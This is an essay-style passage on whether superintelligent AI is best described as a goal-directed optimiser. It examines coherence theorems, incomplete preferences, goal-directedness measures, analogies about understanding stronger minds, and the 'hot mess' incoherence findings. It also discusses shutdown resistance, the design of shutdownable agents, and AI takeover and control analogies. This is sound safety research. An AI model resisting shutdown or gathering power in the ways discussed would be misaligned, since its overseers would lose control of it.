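Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that even the behavioural conclusion can be empty, because the theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories of the world, including everything the agent does, any behaviour maximises some utility function.

Consider a robot that twitches once a second and does nothing else. Let its utility function be:

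U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The robot scores 1 every second, and no other behaviour would score as much, so it is a perfect maximiser. Nobody can drain its money through a cycle of trades either.

A robot that tried to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to guard its power supply and perhaps to build spare robots. Shah's robot lets anyone unplug it, and its utility function fits that behaviour too, because the function assigns the highest utility to falling still at exactly that moment. So we can't conclude that a system will protect itself merely because some utility function describes its behaviour.

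The money pump has a similar weakness. A commenter beneath *Optimization* described a prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a good book every few hours. The prisoner won't choose the same thing every time, but that isn't inconsistent, since food means less to someone who has just eaten. That description is sensible, but an observer who may redescribe the outcomes after every choice can explain away any cycle, including the one that cost the agent 300 units.

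Shah also pointed out that the theorem implies little in a world where the agent can predict everything. The independence and continuity axioms concern probabilities, so they add almost nothing there, and the theorem then says roughly that the agent ranks outcomes consistently. He found it implausible that a consistent ranking alone could make an AI dangerous. He still thought people were likely to build goal-directed AI, but for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

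Yudkowsky objected that Shah had misunderstood how the argument is supposed to work. He said that training based on later outcomes will penalise a system for going round in circles, so it won't leave the system with a preference for circular histories. Byrnes replied that this is a good argument, but that it adds to the theorem the premise that the system has preferences about future outcomes. He is right that this premise needs its own defence, which has to come from facts about training.

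Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagreed with Shah, though she claimed only that coherence arguments imply a pressure towards goals. A reader of Shah's post suggested that this pressure might come from any part of an AI that pursues a goal, since that part will tend to remove behaviour that gets in its way. It is less clear what would happen if several parts had different goals, as shard theory predicts.

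### Preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) attacked the argument at a different point. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms with expected utility, but a separate argument has to show that an agent will suffer needless losses if it breaks an axiom. The money pump shows this for circular preferences. Thornley argues that no argument shows it for completeness.

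An agent violates completeness if it has a preferential gap between two options, meaning it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take either, but if you add $1 to one pot, they will take that one. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might also take either, but they may still have no preference if you add $1 to the egg. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, consider such gaps ubiquitous in ordinary life.

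Gaps can also lead to losses. Suppose this person owns the egg and $1. They have no preference between that and the album, so they might swap for the album. They also have no preference between the album and the egg alone, so they might then swap the album for the egg, which leaves them $1 poorer. Unlike the agent with circular preferences, they had no need to make either swap. Thornley suggests they could prevent the loss by never choosing an option they consider worse than one they have already turned down. Because they gave up the egg with $1, they would refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

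The policy never requires the person to act against their preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive and the person can think ahead and knows which trades are coming. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so assumed that preferences without cycles must form a single ranking. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four axioms in 2022, but his arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness.

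John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, has argued that systems with gaps in their preferences will tend to close them. For example, a system might have two parts, one that values paperclips and one that values stamps, each of which can veto any trade. One trade would gain 10 paperclips and lose 1 stamp, and another would gain 10 stamps and lose 1 paperclip. Each part vetoes one trade, so the system makes neither. If the parts agree beforehand to allow both, the system gains 9 of each. With enough agreements like this, it will act as though it had a fixed exchange rate between paperclips and stamps, and so a single utility function.

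Thornley replied that Wentworth had considered only one way to act on incomplete preferences, in which the agent judges each swap on its own. In the example, an agent that looks ahead to both trades can accept them without deciding how many paperclips a stamp is worth. Agreements might still help when the agent doesn't know which trades it will face, so Wentworth may be right about some systems. But his argument is about what is likely to happen, and no theorem guarantees it.

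Some researchers want to create gaps in an agent's preferences on purpose. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* describes an agent that ranks courses of events of the same length but has no preference between shorter and longer ones. This is meant to keep the agent from going out of its way to prevent or delay its own shutdown. No utility function can represent its preferences, but it could still be extremely good at finding the best course of events of a given length. Thornley's objection therefore counts against the claim that a superintelligence must maximise expected utility, but a system that doesn't maximise expected utility can still be a powerful optimiser in the behavioural sense.

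### When a goal shortens the account

Goertzel's claim 3 was that it may not be *useful* to describe a superintelligence as optimising anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained when such a description is useful. In what he called the "intentional stance", we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. In the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

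*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws are more useful for describing a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case, since its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. The intentional stance suits a game-playing computer well. For example, one of the networks in the Go program AlphaGo plays well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of weights, but we can state its goal in a few words. A goal can therefore be the best description of a system that is not an optimiser in the structural sense.

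Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" addresses whether such a goal is more than a convenient fiction. He printed ten rows of 90 dots, alternating ten black with ten white, and added different amounts of random noise to different copies. Sending any copy dot by dot takes 900 bits. With 1% noise, describing the stripes and listing the nine or so exceptions takes far fewer bits. Dennett considered a pattern real if it allows a shorter description like this. With 50% noise the stripes are gone, and describing them saves nothing. He thought beliefs and desires were real in the same way, so even Martians who could predict people from physics alone would be missing something if they never noticed them.

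We can turn this standard into a test. Suppose an observer lists 64 equally plausible goals before watching a system, so naming one takes 6 bits. The system then makes 20 yes-or-no choices, which take 20 bits to list. To describe the choices using a goal, the observer has to name the goal, give the number of exceptions, and identify them. The number of exceptions can be from 0 to 20, so giving it takes log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. If there is one exception, identifying it takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

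| Choices the goal explains | Naming the goal | Number of exceptions | Which exceptions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 6 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| 18 of 20 | 6 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 18.0 |
| 17 of 20 | 6 | 4.4 | 10.2 | 20.5 |
| 12 of 20 | 6 | 4.4 | 16.9 | 27.3 |

A goal that explains 18 or more of the 20 choices shortens the account. One that explains 12 does not, which is reasonable, since tossing a coin would match ten on average. But a weak tendency can show up in a longer record. If the goal explains 1,200 of 2,000 choices, the account takes about 1,953 bits instead of 2,000. The goal is then probably real but not very informative, because it shortens the account by only about 2%.

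The test also excludes the twitching robot, because the observer can't state its utility function without describing everything it does. As with Goertzel's epicycles, we learn little from the perfect fit. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), a reply to Shah, Ronny Fernandez imagined writing two programs to predict the robot, one that prints "twitch" over and over and another that models the whole world and chooses whichever action maximises the robot's utility function. The second program is longer and predicts no better. A goal-based description therefore has to improve on the best mechanical description as well as on the full list of choices.

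These lengths depend on the language used for the description. Fernandez noted that changing the programming language changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for a long record, but it could easily reverse the result for a record of 20 choices.

The usefulness of a description also depends on who is using it. Shah replied to Fernandez that many people without technical knowledge predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops have goals, which doesn't mean that the laptops will take over the world. Another reader added that the test should not count a mouse as dangerous just because it has goals, and suggested that danger increases with the optimisation power that the best description attributes to a system. This seems right, because passing the test shows that a goal helps to predict a system, but not how much of the world the goal covers or how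 well the system can pursue it.

Another objection was that the test is useless for a proposed AI design, because one would first have to work out how the system would behave, and could then check directly whether it would deceive people. The objection is fair for a system that nobody has run. But if a goal describes an existing system's past choices more briefly than a list of them does, it also predicts choices the system hasn't made yet, which the list cannot do.

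The observer still has to choose which goals to list. A commenter on *Optimization* found it interesting that this choice causes so little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that the preferences of most things we call optimisers stay the same for longer than we need to observe them, and that similar things often have similar preferences. There may be nothing very similar to the first superintelligence, so its observers would have to rely mainly on its preferences being stable. If Goertzel is right about self-transcendence, they could not rely on that stability for long.

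### Measuring how far a goal predicts behaviour

Orseau and colleagues used probability to compare explanations based on goals with explanations based on mechanisms. They placed a triangle in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, moved it along various paths, and computed the probability of each path under two kinds of description. A "device" reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last move. An "agent" tries to reach a balloon by the shortest route but sometimes makes a wrong move. They started with equal probability for both descriptions and updated using Bayes' rule, which favours the one that made the observed path more likely.

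The table converts some of their results into bits, so that a lower number means a better description.

| Path | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 93.0 | 43.7 | Agent |
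| 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device, slightly |

The agent that took 66 steps still counts as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a device would have been unlikely to get there. So a system can be quite bad at pursuing its goal and still be easier to predict from its goal than from its reactions.

The path on which the triangle changes target bears on Goertzel's view that a mind will drop goals as it grows. The 43.7 bits come from a model that allows the triangle to switch goals occasionally. A model in which it keeps one goal throughout needs 132.9 bits, more than a description of it as a device needs. An observer who assumed that goals never change would therefore have missed that the triangle was pursuing goals. But each switch takes extra bits to describe, and if a system changed its goals often enough, describing it by its goals would no longer save any bits.

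The calculation allows only two answers, so it can favour one even when both describe the path poorly. Listing the random path's 100 moves in four directions takes only 200 bits, fewer than either description needs, yet the calculation gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. The result also depends on which goals are considered, and this experiment included only the four balloons.

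MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure that comes in degrees. In their simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To measure how goal-directed it is, one builds a model that pursues cheese with an adjustable level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible:

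probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

If β is 0, the model chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the best action more often. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, a β of about 0.69 fits the mouse best, because the model then goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, as the mouse does. The score is how much better this model predicts the mouse than a coin flip does, measured by the average logarithm of the probability given to each actual choice. The model averages −0.50 and the coin flip −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score the maximum, 0.69.

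In bits, these scores are about 0.28 and 1. Over 20 choices, the saving for the 80% mouse would be about 5.6 bits, slightly less than the 6 bits needed to name a goal in the earlier example. MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't count the bits needed to name the goal, so it can detect a tendency that the message-length test would reject on such a short record.

They also tried the measure on an agent crossing a windy grid beside a cliff. The score fell towards zero as the agent made more of its moves at random. It also fell when they enlarged the target, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because more ways of behaving would then have done well. Success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal, much as an outcome that would probably have happened anyway counts for few bits of optimisation power. But when they used a program to find the utility function that best fitted the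 behaviour, the score stayed high even with a larger target. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, so it seemed to want only that part.

The problem with Shah's robot also arises here, because any agent that acts predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring only goals about the state of the world, excluding the agent's own actions. They therefore think it would not be very insightful to measure how strongly a language model aims at the text it writes. The goal would have to concern something the text affects, such as what its readers believe.

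That choice matters because the score can be misleadingly low if nobody thinks to measure what the system's goals concern. This is a problem when a superintelligence has goals that humans have no words for. One of their theorems helps a little. If a system can affect next year only through the state of the world tomorrow, then it must score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next year's. Observers could find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the system to achieve it, though they would still have to measure tomorrow's world in enough detail.

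Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, score behaviour with a ratio instead. They generate one set of behaviours with a method that favours goal-directed behaviour, such as picking a random reward and finding behaviour that nearly maximises it, and another set with a method that favours it less. If a behaviour is eight times as likely in the first set as in the second, it scores 8. The score depends on how they pick the random rewards, so this method also needs an assumption about which goals are plausible.

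### Telling preferences from mistakes

Even a goal that passes these tests may not be the system's actual goal. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that simplicity alone can't separate a system's preferences from its mistakes. They treated behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents the system's preferences, and a planner, which turns those preferences into actions. Many different pairs of reward function and planner produce exactly the same behaviour, which is all an observer sees.

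Take the system whose goal explained 19 of its 20 choices, and suppose that the exception was the seventh. Here are four accounts of it:

- It wants the goal and made a mistake on the seventh choice.
- It wanted the goal every time except the seventh, and made no mistakes.
- It wants the opposite of the goal but always picks the option that it likes least, except on the seventh choice.
- It wants nothing and follows a rule that happens to produce these choices.

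All four fit the record perfectly and take about the same number of bits to state. The general proof is similar. Any account that reproduces the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Adding a short, fixed instruction to that program, such as "whatever this program does is what the system wants", gives an account that is almost as simple as any could be. A more sensible account, which separates real wants from particular weaknesses, can't be much shorter and may well be longer.

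The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose has the same limitation. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high for wanting cheese as one that always finds it. They mention that one could instead give the mouse that runs away a negative score. This seems natural, but it assumes that systems are more likely to pursue what they want than to avoid it.

People often make such assumptions about one another. If a friend driving to the airport misses the exit, we assume they made a mistake, because we know what people usually want and what sort of mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means we can't get this knowledge from the friend's driving alone, however much of it we watch. We may not have this knowledge about an AI system that differs greatly from people.

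The four accounts predict the same choices as long as the system stays the same, so the result doesn't make the optimiser description useless for forecasting. Their predictions differ when the system becomes more capable. A more capable version should stop making the seventh choice if it was a mistake, but should make it just as reliably, and perhaps more effectively, if it reflected a preference. Researchers could check which happens, but to draw a conclusion they would have to assume that the system's preferences had not changed along with its abilities.

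## Whether humans understand a superintelligence as little as dogs understand humans

People can usually tell a friend's wishes from the friend's mistakes because they know what human life is like. A dog watching the same friend knows much less about it. Goertzel's comparison puts people who describe a superintelligence as an optimiser in the dog's position. He gave it only a few lines, but it contains an argument with four premises:

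1. A dog's concepts cover only a small part of human life.
2. They cover so little because a dog's mind is much weaker than a human's.
3. A superintelligence will exceed humans by at least as much as humans exceed dogs.
4. Optimisation is a human concept, in the way that eating and mating are concepts a dog might have.

If this is right, we should expect "optimiser" to be a partly accurate description of a superintelligence that leaves out most of what it does.

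In his 2015 review, Goertzel agreed with his main opponents, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that the gap between humans and a superintelligence will be very large. They expect it to resemble the gap between a human and a mouse or a bacterium, not the one between Einstein and the village idiot, whose minds are fairly similar. Goertzel also thought that physics allows arrangements of matter and energy far more intelligent than the human brain. He disagrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky about whether the concept of optimisation still applies across such a gap. Other critics deny that a gap of this kind above humans is possible.

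### What the dog knows

Suppose a dog lives with an accountant. It knows roughly when she eats. It can predict that she will leave in the morning and come back in the evening, and that a walk will follow when she picks up the lead. But it has no concept of tax, a salary or an election, so it doesn't understand what she does all day. When she takes it to be vaccinated, it sees a stranger with a needle, and no explanation would make it understand infection.

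A dog has no concept of tax, but in other cases it has the right concept and can't see how it applies. It knows about eating, for example, but can't tell that the accountant goes to work partly in order to eat, because it doesn't understand wages or shops. Similarly, people might watch a superintelligence gather resources, as Bostrom expects it to, and never realise that it was doing so.

The dog's predictions also depend on repetition. It has seen the lead come out hundreds of times, but it has no experience to help it predict what will happen when the accountant starts packing the house into boxes. Much of what a superintelligence does will be new to the people watching, so they will need concepts that work for events they have never seen.

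### Particular drives and an abstract idea

Eating and mating are particular goals, whereas "optimiser" implies only that a system reliably achieves its goal, without specifying what the goal is. The dog's equivalent thought about its owner would be something like "she is after something, and she usually gets it". A dog that could think this would predict her behaviour rather well. If it dug a hole under the fence and saw her fill it, it would expect her to fill the next one too, and to find some other barrier if she ran out of soil. It wouldn't need to know that she was worried about traffic. It might even guess that the boxes had a purpose, though not what the purpose was.

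People also apply the idea of optimisation to things as different as chess programs and natural selection, whereas a dog's idea of eating comes from its own life and the lives of a few similar animals. A concept that already fits several very different things seems more likely to fit another unfamiliar thing, such as a superintelligence, than one drawn from a single way of living.

It is only a bet, however. Aristotle taught that every body moves towards its natural place, so earth falls and fire rises. The idea covered all ordinary matter, and physicists eventually gave it up. Optimisation could be general and wrong in the same way. It could also be general and nearly empty, because an observer who doesn't specify the goal can predict little except that the system will remove obstacles.

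Still, the objection weakens Goertzel's comparison. The dog goes wrong by choosing two human goals out of thousands. People who call a superintelligence an optimiser haven't made that mistake, because they haven't said what its goals are. Goertzel needs a different argument to show they are wrong, such as his claim that a superintelligence will keep changing its goals.

### Whether there is another step up

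The computer scientist Scott Aaronson questioned the dog comparison in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a blog post about the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions. He could imagine superintelligent AI but had "real trouble" with the idea that it would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He based his doubt on the theory of computation.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can work out whether a row of coins contains an even number of heads, because it only has to remember whether the count so far is even or odd. It can't check whether the brackets match in formulas of every length, because it might have to keep count of more open brackets than it has states. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape for notes and can do both. Aaronson points out that no further machine stands as far above Turing machines as they stand above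 finite automata, because above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other one, though perhaps much more slowly. If dogs are below a similar threshold and humans are above it, there can't be another step like the one from dogs to humans.

He concedes that speed could make a great difference, but says we could still follow the thoughts of somebody who thought 10,000 times faster than we do, in "extreme slow motion". One day of that thinking would take an ordinary person about 27 years.

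The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, reaches a similar conclusion in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He rejects the worry that humans will be to AGIs as insects are to humans. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can even out.

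He also argues that we need human concepts such as culture, creativity, disobedience and morality to understand any thinker. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he bases this on the view that every thinker, whatever it is made of, creates knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. If he is right, Goertzel will lose his first bet, that human concepts won't explain most of what a superintelligence does.

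But Deutsch doesn't side with Muehlhauser or Bostrom. He thinks chess programs have improved because people found ways to confine them ever more narrowly to moves that serve one fixed goal. An AGI could decide halfway through a game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. In his view the search for understanding has "no predetermined objective", because objectives are ideas too, and a thinker creates and revises them as it goes. This is very close to Goertzel's account of open-ended intelligence. So someone can reject the dog comparison completely and still doubt that a superintelligence is best described as an optimiser.

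### What universality leaves out

Aaronson and Deutsch rely on a fact about what machines can compute given enough time and storage, but understanding seems to require more than the ability to compute. A person with a book of instructions and unlimited paper could in principle work through every step of a superintelligence's computation without learning what any of it was about. A programmable calculator is also universal, if we ignore its limited memory, and it doesn't understand anything.

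Deutsch also credits people with the ability to create explanations of anything that can be explained. This may be true, but it is a separate claim, and no theorem about computers establishes it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked Deutsch whether everybody could explain what the cleverest people can. He cited a literacy survey in which over a fifth of Americans were at the lowest level, where people may be unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether such people could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. A defender of Deutsch can answer that they lack the training or interest rather than the capacity. That answer is hard to refute or confirm, because one can always blame the training.

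Critics also point to physics. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* cites the astronomer Martin Rees's point that chimpanzees can't grasp quantum mechanics, and adds that most humans, including most physicists, can't either. However, humans invented quantum mechanics and use it to make extremely accurate predictions, so it is a better example of partial understanding than of a subject we can't understand at all.

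Length is a more practical difficulty. Philosophers of mathematics call a proof surveyable if a person can read it through and understand how it works. An explanation of a superintelligence's decision might use only ideas that humans could learn and still be too long to survey. If the system thought 10,000 times as fast as humans, we would need 10,000 years to follow one year of its thinking. Deutsch answers that technology will speed up human thought as well. That may happen, but people with vastly faster brains and larger memories would no longer be the humans whose understanding was in doubt. Somebody who has to decide this year whether to trust a system could not use an explanation that takes 10,000 years to read.

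Universality is therefore a reason to doubt that any subject is impossible for humans to understand in the way that tax is impossible for a dog to understand. But we can infer very little from it about how much of a superintelligence's behaviour a human could understand in a lifetime.

### A short description alongside a complete one

If the full explanation of a superintelligence's behaviour is too long for people to follow, they will have to use a short one that leaves most things out. Goertzel treats this omission as a defect in the optimiser description. Dennett's thought experiment about Martians who can predict people from physics alone is a reason to think the omission need not be a defect.

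*True Believers* (1981) imagines Martians who predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. They don't notice that he could have moved his fingers differently, or used other words, and had exactly the same effect on the market. Anybody who knows that he wants to buy shares can see what all these possible movements have in common.

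Dennett also described a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They hear a woman's side of a phone call with her husband, who will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after calculating the paths of an enormous number of particles, and can't see how the human managed it with so little information.

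A superintelligence might likewise have a complete account of its own workings in terms no human could follow. It could still be trying to achieve something, and people who knew this could predict some of what it would do.

But the human in Dennett's contest already knows about bosses, dinners and wine. A dog listening to the same call would predict nothing, although the pattern is just as real. Dennett's argument shows that a finer description doesn't make a coarser one false, but humans may still lack the coarse concepts that best fit a superintelligence. To find out, they would have to check whether describing the system as pursuing a goal shortens the account of its behaviour.

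### Ants in charge of humans

An accurate but incomplete description of a stronger mind can still do harm if a weaker mind uses it to direct the stronger one. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve the ants' interests, as the ants understand them. He tells the story through short memoirs by the humans.

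In one of them, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters and have covered much of the land with anteater farms. They drop the anteaters one at a time next to an ant colony and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first, which saddens the humans, but on average the arrangement maximises their satisfaction. The ants don't know this is happening and couldn't understand what an anteater farm was if somebody told them.

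Suppose that 20 wild anteaters a year used to attack the colonies. The humans now release 1,000 a year and kill them all, but 50 of them feed on the ants first. The humans kill far more anteaters than before, but the ants suffer more than twice as many attacks.

These humans are optimisers in both the behavioural and the structural sense. An ant that called them an "anteater-killing power" would be right, and could correctly predict that they would kill many anteaters. The ants' mistake was to assume that killing more anteaters would make ants safer, which had been true of everything they knew about. Conitzer's story therefore supports Goertzel's claim that a weaker mind's concepts will miss most of what a stronger one can do. It doesn't support his suggestion that "optimiser" may not be a useful description, because the most useful thing the ants could know about these humans is that they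 are optimisers.

Restricting the stronger mind to ideas that the weaker one can follow also has drawbacks. In another memoir, the humans are allowed to take only actions that ants would recognise. When a fungus spreads, they may steer infected ants away from the colony but may not develop a treatment, and many colonies die.

Conitzer says he needs the ant analogy because no human can give an example of an option that no human could think of. This weakens his argument, which is only as good as the resemblance between the gap from ants to humans and the gap from humans to a superintelligence. He considers that AI might not go very far beyond us. It might understand every subject about as well as a talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study, in which case people could still usefully weigh in on its decisions. He doubts this, because humans appeared so recently that they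 are unlikely to be near the limit of what minds can do. He also doesn't see how anyone could be confident that human brains, roughly as they are now, can understand everything important.

Humans have a large advantage over ants and dogs because they can notice that they are missing a concept, ask about it, and write down what they learn for others. Researchers have tried to learn such concepts from a chess program.

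### Chess concepts that people didn't have

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and became far stronger than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched it for ideas that human players lacked. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, meaning a pattern that is stronger in some positions than in others. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction that separated the two.

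They then filtered the candidates. First, a concept had to be teachable. They trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept only if this student then agreed with the full version more often on new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, a concept had to be new. They kept concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from games played by strong humans.

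In the final stage, four grandmasters each tried to solve puzzles based on some of the remaining concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero chose, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each worked on 36 to 48 puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's moves | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved. There were so few puzzles that the fourth player's gain amounts to about one more correct answer, and practice or luck could explain part of the other players' gains. Schut and colleagues also describe a case in which a player failed to learn the idea. Even so, these results don't fit the dog comparison well, because dogs aren't known to get better at tasks like filling in tax returns after seeing a few dozen examples.

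We can't tell from the study what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because it selected ideas that were easy to teach. Attempts to teach most of the candidate ideas failed even when the student was a chess network, although some of those candidates may not have been real concepts. Results from another network suggest that many of the ideas a chess network uses may be unfamiliar to people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength.

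The grandmasters were missing ideas about how to win, but they always knew that AlphaZero was trying to win. A system can therefore have a goal that a beginner understands even if experts find its thinking strange. But AlphaZero is an easy case because its designers chose its goal. With a superintelligence, people might have to work out the goal as well as the methods.

### Understanding a result and understanding how a system found it

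On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a solution to a much harder problem than a chess puzzle. Imagine a rule that rotates ordinary three-dimensional space around a vertical axis. Points on the horizontal plane through the centre move, but they stay on that plane, so the rule maps the plane into itself. The invariant subspace problem asks whether something similar must happen in a Hilbert space, which extends the familiar ideas of length and angle to infinitely many dimensions. More exactly, it asks whether every bounded linear operator T on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed subspace M, other than the zero point and the whole space, such that

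T(x) is in M for every x in M

The answer is no, because an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found an operator for which no such subspace exists. Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("Five pages against a century of research", 2026) reports that the paper is only five pages long and that a computer has verified its proof. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the formal version, which depends on 55,855 definitions and results, most of them from existing libraries. Three separate proof checkers accepted it. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement matched the original problem rather than an easier one.

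A computer check gives people a very good reason to believe a theorem, but it doesn't help them understand why the theorem is true. In this case, Claude, an AI system, solved a problem that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and mathematicians could follow the solution almost at once. Within days, the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a step-by-step account of Claude's construction, which links together an endless series of small blocks.

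This counts against a simple version of the dog comparison, but mathematics is a favourable case. Proofs are written so that others can check them, and here humans had also chosen the question and the terms used to ask it. If a superintelligence reorganised an economy, nobody could expect a five-page proof that it had done this well. It might also work on questions of its own that people had no reason to ask.

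People may understand a result but know little about how the system found it. Anthropic gave some details of the search behind an earlier result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. The question was what proportion of the function's important zeros must lie on a certain line. Claude combined several earlier papers by human mathematicians to raise the proven minimum from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic could describe the main idea in a short paragraph.

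Claude produced 31 million tokens (words and pieces of words) over the two sessions of the search. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 23 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need about nine months to read them all. Anthropic also published Claude's own explanation of how it reached the result. It is far more practical to read, but a reader would have to compare it with the record of the search to know how accurate it is. That record contains what Claude wrote but not the activity inside the network that produced the writing, much of which researchers can't yet explain.

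Goertzel was therefore wise to make separate bets about a superintelligence's behaviour and its internal structure. People's success in following these proofs is some evidence against the bet about behaviour, at least for work that humans ask for, but hardly any against the bet about structure. A mathematician who has understood every line of the five pages still can't tell which ideas the model would try on a different problem, but can be fairly sure that it would keep looking for a solution.

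## Whether AI systems behave more like optimisers as they become more capable

In 2022 Soares warned of a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities would suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour would not. He argued that many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking. A commenter on his post asked why an AI should also learn to pursue goals coherently at about the same time. An AI might become superhuman at science well before it consistently pursued the same goals across situations.

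The commenter imagined someone before the industrial revolution arguing that, because matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, people who learned to harness enormous amounts of energy would soon create enormous amounts of matter. The premise is true, but creating one kilogram of matter takes at least 25 billion kilowatt-hours. Similarly, even if thinking well and pursuing goals could be just as closely related, an AI could have a great deal of one and very little of the other.

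AI systems can now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, such as the invariant subspace problem. If coherence about goals develops alongside problem-solving ability, these systems should already be fairly coherent, and more capable models should be more coherent than less capable ones. Researchers have looked for this trend in models' mistakes, their stated preferences, how they treat whatever grades them, and how well they keep to a goal under pressure. Most of the models they tested are older than the one that solved the invariant subspace problem, so the experiments are better evidence of a trend than of how the newest systems behave.

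### Scattered mistakes and steady ones

An optimiser with the wrong goal should keep going wrong in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study how models fail. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times, with some randomness in how it answered, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

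Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 1 and a model's answers average 0.7, with a variance of 0.03. The bias is 0.3, so the squared bias is 0.09, and adding the variance gives an error of 0.12. The incoherence is 0.03/0.12, or 0.25, which means that a quarter of the error comes from inconsistency.

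A model can become more incoherent even as its bias and variance both shrink. If a better model's answers average 0.9 with a variance of 0.02, its squared bias is 0.01 and its total error is only 0.03. But its incoherence has risen to 0.67, because its squared bias has shrunk faster than its variance.

The project grew out of a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers. His "hot mess theory" holds that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour tends to become less coherent and harder to describe with a single goal. He had one group of people rank AI models, well-known humans, non-human beings and organisations by intelligence, while a different group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is weak evidence, partly because people know much more about a famous person's contradictions than about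 a mouse's.

The 2026 experiments are more informative. Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

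Among the Qwen3 models tested, which had up to 32 billion weights, the larger ones made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. They were also less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy.

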